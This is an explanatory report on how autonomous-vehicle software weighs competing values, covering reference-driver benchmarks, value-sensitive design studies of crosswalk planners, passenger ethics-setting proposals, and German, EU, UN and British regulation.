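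For a July 2024 report on whose problems Tesla fixed first, Business Insider interviewed more than a dozen current and former workers, all but one of them anonymous (Electrek, 2024). They said that clips from Elon Musk's cars received meticulous scrutiny and that data from well-known drivers such as YouTubers got "VIP" treatment. Four said they had been told to prioritize fixing the software for Musk and other people with large online audiences. One felt that they were "purposefully making his car better" and called this dishonest.

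Correcting a system's mistakes on Musk's route is different from copying how he drives, so it does not follow that Teslas learned to drive like him. Prioritising his route would improve the software at the junctions he uses, and possibly at similar ones elsewhere, but faults on other people's streets would take longer to fix. It would also make videos by famous owners a poor guide to how the car drives for everyone else. The workers could describe the priority they gave these clips, but measuring its effect would require failure rates for both the favoured routes and comparable ones.

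### The UN's careful driver

A company that cannot read its car's priorities from the code needs a standard for judging the car's behavior. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a car to handle certain emergencies at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. It offers two simulated drivers as guidance. If a simulated driver avoids the crash in a given situation, the crash counts as preventable, and the automated car should avoid it too.

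Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe how the two drivers, which can brake but not steer away, react when another vehicle cuts in. The first driver ignores the other vehicle until it strays more than 37.5 cm from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. Its braking reaches 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds. The second driver predicts whether the two paths will cross and brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s² for a developing risk and up to 6 m/s² for an imminent one.

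Whether a crash counts as preventable can depend on small changes in these numbers. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s when another, at 20 m/s, begins to cut in 18 metres ahead. By the time the first simulated driver brakes, the gap is 6.5 metres, and the driver hits the other car while going about 24 km/h faster than it. A driver who braked just as hard but reacted half a second sooner would avoid the crash with about 2 metres to spare. If an automated vehicle crashed here, the crash would count as unpreventable under the first standard but preventable under the second.

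The regulation gives no sources or reasons for the first driver's values, although the Japanese carmakers' association JAMA has published some background. Olleja and colleagues tested both drivers on 38 real near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. They reconstructed each cut-in, removed the human's braking and let the simulated driver respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

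The first driver model braked later than the real person in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked, and it crashed in three events where the real person did not. In all three, the other vehicle cut in quickly, but the model waits just as long for a fast cut-in as for a slow one. The second model avoided every crash but was often overcautious. It braked before the real person in 28 of the 38 events, and once for a vehicle still two lanes away.

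The comparison somewhat favored the real drivers, because the sample left out crashes and cases of distraction. The advantage was probably small, since only 3 of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group drove about as safely as average or somewhat less safely. Doing worse than these drivers is therefore a real fault in a model of a careful driver, though three crashes are too few to show how much worse it did.

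A benchmark that reacts too late passes cars that hit people a careful human driver would have avoided. Olleja and colleagues also object to one that reacts too early, because it may demand more of the software than any human could manage. That objection holds only if software should not be required to exceed human ability. Someone who thinks a machine should avoid every crash it can would see little wrong with a stricter test, as long as it does not reward unnecessary braking.

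The UN has since kept the idea and made it more general. Its June 2026 rules for automated driving require systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed change to the accompanying guidance, which would treat the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept, and no single approach would count as better than the others, so a company could use its own reference driver.

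### Waymo's reference drivers

Waymo already has two benchmarks. The older is NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. Waymo used it, along with other methods, to decide when to remove the human from the driver's seat in Chandler, downtown Phoenix and San Francisco, and has since used it to evaluate new software releases (Waymo, 2022).

NIEON never looks away, gets tired or drinks, so no real person drives like it all the time. Its response time depends on the situation, and Waymo estimates it from real crashes and near-crashes in which people had to revise what they expected to happen. NIEON also brakes harder than the UN's first driver. From 30 m/s, it would stop in about 58 metres once braking begins, compared with 68 metres.

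Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared Waymo's software with NIEON, a model of an attentive driver, in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software replaced a driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake. It needed an emergency manoeuvre in 16 cases and avoided 12 of those collisions, while NIEON avoided 10. The software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%, so NIEON left more than twice as much risk. A difference of two collisions in 16 is small, and Waymo built both the software and NIEON. Still, an attentive driver is much harder to outperform than the people in the original crashes, many of whom police had recorded as impaired.

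The comparison is less complete for routine driving. NIEON takes over at the moment of conflict, at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen. Scanlon and colleagues designed it this way to isolate the emergency response. If the software followed too closely, NIEON would start from the same short distance, and the result would not reveal the mistake. A car can therefore outperform NIEON in every test and still leave less room than a careful person would.

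In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model it describes as a "careful and competent" human. ReD can also anticipate a risk and avoid entering a conflict, so it could be used to test some of NIEON's assumptions. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use and is working with regulators and standards bodies to agree on such models.

In the research behind ReD, by Schumann and colleagues at Waymo and Delft University of Technology, the simulated driver judges another vehicle's distance and approach by how large it looks and how fast that size grows, though it cannot detect very slow growth. It predicts several paths for the other vehicle, favouring those that obey the rules of the road. It also keeps a running total of how badly its current plan fits what is happening, which the researchers call surprise, and looks for a new plan once the total passes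 a threshold. In one simulation, the driver needed 0.6 seconds to notice that the car ahead was braking, 0.6 seconds for the surprise to build up and 0.2 seconds to move a foot between pedals.

It chooses the new plan by weighing collisions and safety margins against keeping its speed, staying in lane and avoiding harsh braking or steering. The benchmark therefore contains a weighted trade-off much like a planner's cost function.

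| Reference driver | Starts to brake | Hardest braking | Stops from 30 m/s after braking begins | Can swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN, first model | 1.15 s after noticing a cut-in, if a collision is under 2 s away | 7.6 m/s² | 68 m | No |
| UN, second model | When predicted paths conflict | 6 m/s² | 82 m | No |
| NIEON | After a delay estimated from real conflicts | 8.3 m/s² | 58 m | Yes |
| ReD's research model | When surprise passes a threshold, plus 0.2 s between pedals | Generally no harder than needed | Varies | Yes |

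All four drivers pay attention, but some keep more human weaknesses than others. Schumann and colleagues adjusted their model by hand until it behaved like people in earlier studies, including participants in a driving simulator at Leeds. Most of those participants crashed when an oncoming car headed straight at them. The model crashed in 82% of its runs, and in 52% when it could evaluate ten times as many plans. At a simulated intersection where another car failed to yield, the model nearly always avoided a collision without the assumption that other drivers would obey the rules.

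These weaknesses make the model a better account of human driving but a more lenient test for a machine. A car with radar measures speed directly and doesn't need time to move a foot between pedals. If it crashes where the model crashes, the company can argue that an attentive person would have crashed too. That is a fair defence if the standard is what other road users may reasonably expect, but the 0.2 seconds a person takes to switch pedals is irrelevant to whether the company could have prevented the injury. "Careful and competent" also suggests a better-than-average driver, while the published model reproduces typical attentive participants, so a company that adopts the model should say which standard it means.

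The choice of people also matters. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the model only in British and North American settings. They list assumptions that may fail elsewhere, including what drivers expect at a red light and how acceptable it is to move into someone else's lane.

A simpler standard is the crash record of everyone on the same roads, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often, which is evidence against the idea that they constantly surprise the drivers behind them. Average drivers are an easier standard to beat than NIEON, but a crash rate also reflects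 the conflicts a car avoided by slowing down early or keeping its distance.

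## What changes when a team writes its values down first?

Evaluators use crash records and reference drivers to judge a car after its designers have chosen the weights or the training data. Before anyone sets a parameter, a team can also write a value specification, a statement of which interests the software should weigh and how. The best-known method for this is value-sensitive design, which began in information technology in the 1990s.

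### From a value to a requirement

A team using value-sensitive design first lists everyone the product affects, including people who never use it. The team then names what each of them cares about, looks for conflicts, and turns its decisions into requirements that engineers can build and test. The textbook chapter *Designing for Values* describes this last step as moving down a hierarchy from abstract values to concrete requirements.

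*About VSD*, a page on the method's website, distinguishes the designers' own values from those the technology explicitly supports and those of the people it affects. At a car company, for example, a designer may like a brisk ride, the company may promise safety, and a cyclist may want two metres of clearance. If the designer writes "road users want to keep moving" on everyone's behalf, the designer's own preference becomes an official requirement.

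Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer (2020), in *Value Sensitive Design in the Development of Driverless Vehicles*, give an example from autoELF, a driverless family car meant to carry children and elderly people on their own. A health monitor in the car could help a passenger who falls ill, but it would also collect private data. To examine such a conflict, Graubohm and colleagues propose that designers work out whom the monitor affects and which values clash, ask those people whether the worry is real and how much it matters to them, and check whether particular sensors or ways of handling data make the conflict better or worse. If the team decides against keeping the data, it requires the system to delete the data after the ride, which an inspector can test, unlike a requirement to "respect privacy".

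Conflicts in driving are usually about amounts, such as how much to slow down for someone who may step into the road. The requirement therefore needs a number as well, unlike one for a yes-or-no choice such as deleting a file.

### The crosswalk behind a parked vehicle

Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk it cannot fully see. They started from safety, legality and mobility, three values that human drivers balance, and designed software that controls the car's speed based on the likelihood that somebody is crossing. They then ran it on a research car on a closed course.

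The software treats the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions when some facts are hidden. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the world, and updates it with every sensor reading. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,\alpha_a(s)$$

Here $b(s)$ is the probability of state $s$, and $\alpha_a(s)$ is the total reward the planner expects if it takes action $a$ in that state. Suppose, with invented scores, that driving on is worth 90 if nobody is crossing and −200 if somebody is, while slowing down is worth 70 and 40 respectively. The car then drives on if the chance that somebody is crossing is below about 8%, and slows down if it is higher.

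The designers build their values into the reward. Thornton worked through two rounds of the design in her doctoral thesis. In *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections*, Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues (2019) set out the terms she used. They name the car's occupants, the pedestrians and the other vehicles in the traffic as the three groups with a stake in the crossing. They also extended her specification into more detailed requirements for their own controller.

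| Value | Term in Thornton's reward | Requirement in Kapania and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and legality | Two terms that encourage stopping while a pedestrian is in the crosswalk | Avoid a collision however small a gap the pedestrian accepts; be able to follow the stop and yield laws of all 50 states |
| Efficiency | Encourages higher speed when there is no pedestrian | Stay close to the speed of traffic; do not yield until the pedestrian starts to cross |
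| Smoothness | Discourages abrupt changes in acceleration | Normally brake and accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² |

Even "legality" has to be turned into specific rules, which vary by state. In California, the car must treat the crosswalk as occupied until the pedestrian has reached the far end, while in Louisiana it must do so only while the pedestrian is in the car's half.

### What the numbers did

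Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, gives actual figures for an earlier planner of this type. This study did not use value-sensitive design, but it does show what happens when an engineer puts a price on each aim. A large parked vehicle hides part of a crosswalk on a two-lane road. The planner receives these rewards:

- +100 for reaching the end of the 60-metre path
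- −50 for failing to yield when a pedestrian is crossing
- −5 for driving faster than 6 m/s when the car cannot see a pedestrian crossing

The last figure reflects a priority between the passengers and somebody who may not be there. Driving the whole path at 6 m/s instead of 10 adds four seconds to the passengers' trip. If the car responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², the lower speed also cuts the stopping distance from 12 metres to 6.

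A reader can check such a list. Thornton describes the speeding penalty as orders of magnitude smaller than the penalty for a collision, but her list has no collision penalty, and the penalty for not yielding is only ten times the speeding penalty. A less visible problem is that rewards in this kind of model add up step by step. A car that keeps moving while somebody crosses receives the −50 again at each step, so the weight of that penalty against the +100 depends partly on how long a step lasts, which a reviewer would probably take for a programming detail.

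In simulation, Thornton compared the planner with a simple baseline, which slows the car in proportion to how much of the road is hidden from its sensors, and with an ideal controller that is always given the pedestrian's location.

| Controller | Pedestrian hidden behind the parked vehicle | Pedestrian in view |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Yields | Yields |
| Baseline | Slows, speeds up again and narrowly misses the pedestrian | Stops |
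| Planner with a belief about pedestrians | Slows to about 2 m/s and gets stuck behind the parked vehicle | Barely gets round the vehicle, then stops at the crosswalk |

The planner avoided a near miss with the hidden pedestrian, but its passengers did not get past the parked vehicle. At 2 m/s, the planner no longer planned far enough ahead to find a way around it. Thornton calls this behavior too conservative.

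The excess caution may come from the planner's estimates and shortcuts rather than from valuing pedestrians highly. The planner starts by assuming that a pedestrian is as likely to be crossing as not, and that its detector is only modestly better than random guessing at noticing one. Thornton wants to improve the model of what the sensors report. Her solver also assumes that all uncertainty will vanish at the next step, so it assigns no value to creeping forward for a better view, which a careful driver would do. Rewriting the values would not correct these assumptions.

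The comparison also does not show what value-sensitive design adds. The planner did better than the baseline with the hidden pedestrian because it allowed for a person it could not detect, and an engineer could have built that in without listing any stakeholders.

### Similar specifications, different driving

Kapania and colleagues compared their controller with Thornton's later planner in 1,500 simulated crossings, 750 for each. Their controller has four modes: drive normally, yield, brake hard and speed up. Both systems kept a safe distance from the pedestrian every time, though the speed limit was only 4.5 m/s.

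Although the two controllers came from much the same written values, they treated a pedestrian waiting at the kerb quite differently. Thornton's planner slowed even when the pedestrian was waiting for the car to pass, because the person might still step out. The other controller held its speed until the pedestrian moved. Thornton's also braked earlier and more gently in some cases where the pedestrian did cross.

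Anyone who reads the specification can see part of the difference. Kapania and colleagues, for example, list "do not yield until the pedestrian starts to cross" under efficiency. This requirement gives moving traffic priority over a waiting pedestrian, and a pedestrians' group that read it could object.

Other choices remain in the parameters. Where the law does not require a stop, the controller drives on ahead of a walking pedestrian if its time advantage is large enough:

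$$t_{\text{adv}} = \frac{x_v - x_p}{\dot{x}_p} - \frac{d}{v}$$

The first term is the time the pedestrian, walking at speed $\dot{x}_p$, needs to get from $x_p$ to the car's position $x_v$. The second is the time the car, travelling at speed $v$, needs to cover the distance $d$ to its stopping point. Suppose the pedestrian is 9 metres away and walks at 1.2 m/s, while the car is 14 metres from its stopping point and travels at 7 m/s. The advantage is 7.5 minus 2, or 5.5 seconds. Kapania and colleagues set the threshold at 4 seconds, so the car drives on. With a threshold of 6 seconds it would yield, and the written requirements are compatible with either threshold.

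A specification also covers only the interests that someone wrote down. If a pedestrian steps out when the car can no longer stop in time, the controller accelerates to get clear of the crosswalk. In simulation, this kept the car at least 2 metres from the pedestrian, which satisfies the requirement to avoid a collision. But the simulated pedestrians walked on at a constant speed, whereas a real person who sees a car speed up towards the crosswalk may freeze or jump back. The smoothness requirement protects only the people inside the car, and no other requirement in the table protects the pedestrian from being frightened.

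### Words that need a definition

Team members can also agree on values without noticing that they mean different things by the same words. Poszler's doctoral thesis from Munich, *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (2024), proposes a model for how a self-driving car should decide in hazardous traffic and lists value-laden terms that need technical specification. She also co-wrote the paper on the Munich planner.

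Her model adjusts its calculation to how critical a situation is, considers who is responsible for it, and protects vulnerable road users. An engineer would have to define all three ideas before writing any code:

- **Critical.** If different rules apply once a situation becomes critical, somebody must decide whether that happens two seconds before a predicted collision or four, and how probable the collision has to be.
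- **Vulnerable.** Pedestrians and cyclists clearly qualify. A motorcyclist has no vehicle body for protection either, but rides as fast as the cars. People in a very small car beside a truck have a body around them that may not help much.
- **Responsible.** A pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk may have broken a rule, or the nearest crosswalk may be half a kilometre away. The Munich planner's responsibility term needs a figure for each case.

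Everyone on a team would vote for "protect vulnerable road users," but someone would probably object to a definition that leaves out motorcyclists. It is more useful to have that argument before the software exists than after a crash.

### Sixteen people and one pedestrian

In 2016, NHTSA asked developers to explain how they had handled conflicts among values, as one of fifteen items in a voluntary safety letter. Some manufacturers and engineering bodies supported the idea but said engineers had no method for doing it. The agency dropped the item a year later.

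In *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles*, Millar, Paz and colleagues (2020) tried to supply the method by turning value-sensitive design into a series of short exercises. They piloted the exercises in seven workshops, five of them at a large technology firm. They then studied a four-hour workshop at Stanford with 16 people from companies connected with automated vehicles. Most were engineers, and the others included managers and computer scientists. The organisers put colleagues into different groups so that nobody would fall into their usual role.

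Each group had to decide what a car should do when it is travelling at 25 mph, 100 feet from a crosswalk, and a pedestrian at the edge has a 20% chance of stepping out. They received California's crosswalk law and graphs of stopping distances and injuries.

The problem is well chosen because the car must decide right away whether to slow down. It will reach the crosswalk in 2.7 seconds. At the comfortable 2 m/s² that Kapania and colleagues use, it needs 31 metres to stop, slightly more than it has. If it waits one second, it will have to brake at 3.2 m/s². Under the braking rule for uncertain hazards, a 20% chance that somebody steps out justifies slowing at once if failing to slow for that person is more than four times as bad as slowing unnecessarily.

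The groups first attempted the task without guidance for 15 minutes. After a short introduction, they listed stakeholders, picked three to five, and wrote down those stakeholders' goals and values. They then described up to four conflicts by completing the sentence "[value 1] conflicts with [value 2] because …". In one example from the workshop material, pedestrians and passengers both want to get where they are going, and neither can go first without delaying the other. The groups could remove a conflict (for instance, with a footbridge), give each side part of what it wanted, or choose one side. Finally, they sketched a solution and presented it.

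Before the introduction, some groups had considered the pedestrian and the car's occupant. Afterwards, their lists of stakeholders were much longer. Millar and colleagues count this as a success, but they had told the groups to aim to list at least 20, so longer lists were almost guaranteed.

The participants' comments are better evidence. One engineer said that in earlier projects the team would pick something that mattered to one group and "implicitly prioritize one over the other". Treating each conflict as a separate step, the engineer said, made people weigh both sides. Several participants thought they could use parts of the method at work.

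They also had trouble with it. One found it hard to say what anybody's values were. Another complained that there was no logical way to decide which stakeholders to consider first, and said the group had "worried about personal morals or bias". Millar and colleagues had deliberately left that choice open so that groups would look beyond the obvious people. Choosing stakeholders is also the step where a designer's own priorities can most easily enter, since a group that drops the cyclist from its shortlist will not write down any conflict involving cyclists.

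No product changed as a result of the workshop. The groups produced sketches, and the study analysed what people said about the exercise. It did not test the sketches in traffic or compare their safety with that of the first attempts. The people who designed the method also ran the workshop and led the discussion in which participants assessed the method, which may have encouraged polite answers.

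### The people in the room

The engineers at Stanford had to imagine what pedestrians value. One participant said that people might surprise you if you asked them, and that their behavior may also differ from their answers.

Graubohm and colleagues likewise limited the first round of their work on the family car to the design team, and they say a product for sale would need outside advice. Their list of stakeholders has ten entries. Five cover people who develop, finance, maintain, operate or provide the service, while pedestrians, cyclists and truck drivers share the single entry "traffic participants". This grouping did little harm because they were designing functions for the inside of the car. In the design of a planner, it would combine people whose interests conflict at a crosswalk.

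Inviting a cyclist and a blind pedestrian to the meeting would help, but it would not make the result representative. The team would still have to decide how much influence they should have when an engineer says their proposal would slow every trip by a minute. A written specification can at least record who took part and which objections the team rejected.

### A standard and a survey

IEEE 7000, a standard published in 2021, sets out a formal process for doing this with any system. A team that follows it describes how and where people will use the system and identifies those it affects. The team identifies their values by considering the system's benefits and harms, the character traits it might strengthen or weaken, and people's duties. It then ranks the values and writes requirements that others can trace back to them. During design, the team manages threats to those values as risks and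 keeps records it can share with stakeholders.

The standard prescribes the steps and leaves the ranking of values to the team. Two carmakers could both comply even if one's planner slows for anybody near the kerb and the other's never does. Traceability is still useful. If a company's records link a 4-second threshold to "efficiency", an auditor can ask what pedestrians got in return. The auditor can also spot a threshold that the records link to no value, which shows that nobody made that choice openly.

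One very small survey suggests that companies have limited interest in such tools. In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) built a free online guide that sorts existing ethics methods by stage of software development and includes a page for automated vehicles. In January 2024 they emailed a survey to 40 companies in the industry and received nine responses. All nine respondents found the guide relatable, but when asked about adopting it, three said yes and three said no. People who answer a survey about ethics probably care more about the subject than those who don't, so interest across the industry may be even lower.

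The respondents wanted worked examples and step-by-step instructions, and they asked which steps were critical. Hladikova and colleagues warn that their tool could encourage superficial compliance. A team with a deadline can fill in a table of stakeholders in an afternoon without changing its parameters.

Five of the nine respondents said that ethics came up most of the time or always during testing, and three said the same of the design stage. By the time testing starts, the designers have chosen most of the weights, so a specification written then is more likely to justify their choices than to guide them.

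### Whether the driving improves

None of these studies shows that cars drive more safely or fairly because a team wrote its values down first. Thornton and colleagues showed that a planner designed this way can run in real time on a car, Millar and colleagues recorded engineers' opinions of a workshop, and the survey was about a website. The Munich planner reduced simulated harm to cyclists and pedestrians by counting their risk, which is a reason to include their interests in the formula. But a single engineer could add a term for that risk without a written specification, so the result doesn't show that writing one leads teams to include it.

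The better-supported benefit is that other people can check the work. If the team has written that its cars must leave cyclists 1.5 metres, a tester can measure whether a car does so, even if a trained network with no clearance setting drives it. Without that statement, a tester who finds that the car leaves 1.1 metres cannot tell whether the company intended it.

Researchers could cheaply test whether a written value specification helps reviewers spot changes that conflict with it. They could secretly alter some of a set of planners, for example by reducing the clearance for cyclists or raising the reward for speed near crosswalks, then give reviewers the parameters and simulated drives of the whole set. Half the reviewers would also receive the specification. If they found no more of the alterations than the others did, the document would have little use as a check. To test whether writing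 a specification improves the driving itself, researchers would have to randomly assign design teams to write one or not, give them all the same planner to tune, and compare the risk and delay that each finished version imposes on pedestrians, cyclists, passengers and other drivers.

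## Who should set these values, and what should be disclosed?

A team that writes down a clearance of 1.5 metres for cyclists still has to justify that choice to people outside the company. Carmakers know what their cars can do, but the people inside the cars pay them. Passengers have a stake in their own safety and time, but they do not bear the risk to cyclists. Regulators answer to elected governments, but they work slowly and know less about the software than carmakers do. The public includes everyone at risk, but the Munich survey showed how hard it is to turn people's moral preferences into weights that work in traffic.

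### A knob for the passenger

In *The Ethical Knob*, the Bologna legal scholars Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) propose letting the passenger choose the car's values, using a control with altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings. They designed it for unavoidable crashes, but the arithmetic applies to any decision that divides risk among people.

In the continuous version, the passenger picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1 as the weight of the passenger's life, and a third party's life gets the rest, $1-x$. Let $p_s$ be the probability that swerving kills the passenger and $p_t$ the probability that staying on course kills the third party. The car swerves if

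$$x\,p_s < (1-x)\,p_t$$

In their example, $x$ is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing the other person. The weighted risks are 0.30 for the passenger and 0.36 for the other person, so the car swerves. If the other person's risk falls to 70%, their weighted risk drops to 0.28 and the car stays on course, although an impartial car would still swerve. With $x$ at 0.95, the car would hit a pedestrian it was certain to kill rather than accept a 10% chance of killing its passenger.

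The argument for the knob is partly legal. Drivers who harm someone else to save their own lives can often plead necessity. Programmers are in no danger themselves, so they probably could not use the same defence, but a passenger who chose the setting might. The passenger could still owe damages, and Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings. They also worry that buyers might refuse cars with a compulsory impartial setting, and that carmakers allowed to choose the setting would favour the passenger.

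Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, warned that an ethics setting that shields the company from blame may leave users solely responsible. Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020), in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*, see this shift as an advantage and defend adjustable settings partly because they make it clearer who is responsible for what a machine does.

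It is fair to hold passengers responsible for their setting only if they can foresee what it will do, and in ordinary traffic they often can't. In the earlier example of two ways past a cyclist, leaving more room gave the passengers a risk of 4 and the cyclist 3, while passing closer gave them 1 and 5. Using the knob's weights, the total is $3+x$ for leaving more room and $5-4x$ for passing closer, so the car leaves more room only if $x$ is below 0.4. If a passenger chose the impartial setting, 0.5, the car would therefore pass close to the cyclist, perhaps without the passenger realising it.

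The necessity defence would not help here either, because the passenger could avoid the danger by waiting behind the cyclist.

### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that everybody would be worse off if people could choose their own settings. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) summarises their example of three people in two cars. The expected number of deaths is 1 if every car minimises deaths and 1.5 if every car protects its own passengers.

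These totals fit a dilemma in which one car carries two people, the other carries one, and everybody in one of the cars must die. Chance determines who travels alone and which car makes the decision. A car that minimises deaths always spares the pair, while a selfish car always spares itself. For Johanna, the driver in the example, the chances of dying are then:

| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their own passengers |
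|---|---|---|
| **Johanna's car minimises deaths** | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Johanna's car protects its own passengers** | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Whatever the others choose, Johanna lowers her risk by one-sixth if she picks the selfish setting. The others have the same incentive, but if everyone acts on it, each person's risk rises from 1/3 to 1/2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a worse result for all.

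Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should prescribe a single setting that minimises harm to everyone affected. Sell (2023), in *Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles*, also favours a mandatory setting, but mentions that taxes or insurance could instead discourage cars that prioritise their own passengers by making them more expensive.

The argument depends on people changing places. Johanna accepts the rule because she may be in the pair next time. A driver who never cycles gains nothing from a rule that gives cyclists more room, so that rule needs a different justification, such as fairness to people who don't benefit from the trip.

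In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both options. He objects that a selfish setting uses other people merely as a means to save the passenger, and that a mandatory setting takes a moral decision away from individuals and lets the state sacrifice some people to save others. He thinks a mandatory setting could frighten the public, much as a compulsory lottery for organ donors would. He would give the car no rule for choosing between lives. Designers can leave out such a rule, but they must still choose a following distance, because a car behind another vehicle always keeps some distance from it.

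### Choice within limits

Jason Millar, the philosopher whose team later studied the Stanford workshop, complained in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014) that people were debating what a self-driving car should do in a crash but not who should decide. He regards such a car as a moral proxy, a device that carries out a moral choice on someone's behalf. Contissa and colleagues quote his view that designers "should reasonably strive to build options into self-driving cars" so that users can make that choice.

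The word "reasonably" allows a position between an unrestricted knob and a single compulsory setting. Contissa and colleagues would also limit the knob. Each legal system would decide how much selfishness to allow, and the manufacturer would be liable if the knob offered an illegal setting. The Munich planner could also use different weights for different cultures or even individuals, but Geisslinger and colleagues leave open how far such adjustment should go.

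For ordinary driving, the limits on passengers' choices should depend on who is affected. Gentler acceleration mostly takes up passengers' own time, so they can reasonably choose it. They should not be able to reduce the clearance for cyclists, who have no say in the setting. Following distance affects the people in front and behind as well as the passengers, so a regulator could set a minimum of 1.6 seconds and let passengers choose anything up to 2.5. Tesla's speed profiles do not separate choices this way, because they combine speed with lane changes.

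### What official texts require

Germany's ethics commission published its code in 2017. Bracanović quotes it as saying that "human lives must not be 'offset' against each other". The code is more flexible about ordinary traffic. Geisslinger and colleagues cite its support for "balancing risks", though it gives no weights for them. The code also calls for public guidance on how to program these cars, reviewed by an independent body.

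The code prepared the way for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021. Under section 1e of the amended Road Traffic Act, a driverless car needs an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes the act's "(non-)regulation" of such dilemmas, because it leaves much undecided. Section 1e also doesn't specify how much risk a car may impose on a cyclist to save its passengers time.

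The European Commission's expert group made 20 nonbinding recommendations in 2020. It treated crash dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, it also held that no single principle is enough to distribute risk ethically. The group recommended auditing the software and making decisions less opaque.

UN Regulation No. 157 sets a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead for automated lane keeping, while the broader UN regulation of June 2026 requires a system to meet the standard of a competent and careful human driver. The newer regulation also requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, monitor their cars in use and submit a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-based argument that the car is safe enough. In June 2026, Britain's transport ministry expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027.

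A separate UN regulation, No. 171, covers systems that a human must supervise. *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that Tesla has renamed Full Self-Driving in Europe and that a new version of this regulation could make its approval possible in the EU and the United Kingdom.

American federal law sets no following distance for automated vehicles. NHTSA relies largely on recalls and on crash reports, which companies must file under an order it issued in 2021 and amended in 2025. China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance in September 2025. The standard would require tests of how cars handle a set of traffic situations and how well they monitor the driver.

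### Britain's safety principles

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a self-driving vehicle must drive "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an "acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The act therefore accepts some risk of infractions, but the government can suspend a vehicle's authorisation after a single one. The act covers only vehicles that travel without a person watching and ready to intervene, so it excludes supervised systems like Tesla's.

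The government must write a statement of safety principles, after consulting groups that represent industry, road users and road safety. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first version. Later versions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects. This gives elected politicians a say in the standard, but they will vote on principles that officials and companies must then turn into numbers.

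The Department for Transport's June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*, proposes a standard equivalent to "careful and competent human drivers". According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, there are ten draft principles, which cover vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. ITS UK, an industry body, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) and lists the protection of vulnerable road users among its main areas.

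When an earlier government proposed much the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, which industry called unrealistic and impossible to measure. But the proposed standard is also hard to measure, because the people consulted never agreed on what counts as careful and competent driving. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version for automated lane keeping, based on a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

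Respondents also suggested "transparent and risk-based decision taking" as a principle, but the two principles the Department for Transport developed specifically for automated vehicles concern staying within the authorised limits and designing for local conditions. The act requires a public register that names the company responsible for each authorised vehicle, and lets the government make companies share information with public authorities or insurers. Neither provision requires companies to tell the public how closely their cars follow or pass other people.

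None of this applies on the road yet. The main part of the act was still not in force in June 2026, and the government cannot authorise vehicles under it until the principles take effect. The consultation closed on 9 September. The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the principles to reach Parliament in 2027, and Beyond the Vote (2026), in a summary of parliamentary correspondence, gives late 2027 as the date for the full framework.

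| Text | What it does | Who gets the details | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics code, 2017 | States principles | Recommends public guidance | Advisory |
| German law, 2021 | Sets a standard for avoiding accidents | The vehicle authority, on request | In force |
| EU expert report, 2020 | States principles for sharing risk | Recommends audits | Advisory |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Fixes a minimum headway up to 60 km/h | Approval authorities | In force |
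| UN automated driving regulation, 2026 | Sets a driving standard and requires a safety case | Approval authorities | Expected to take effect in early 2027 |
| British act and draft principles | Set a driving standard | Government; the public can see the register | Not yet operating |
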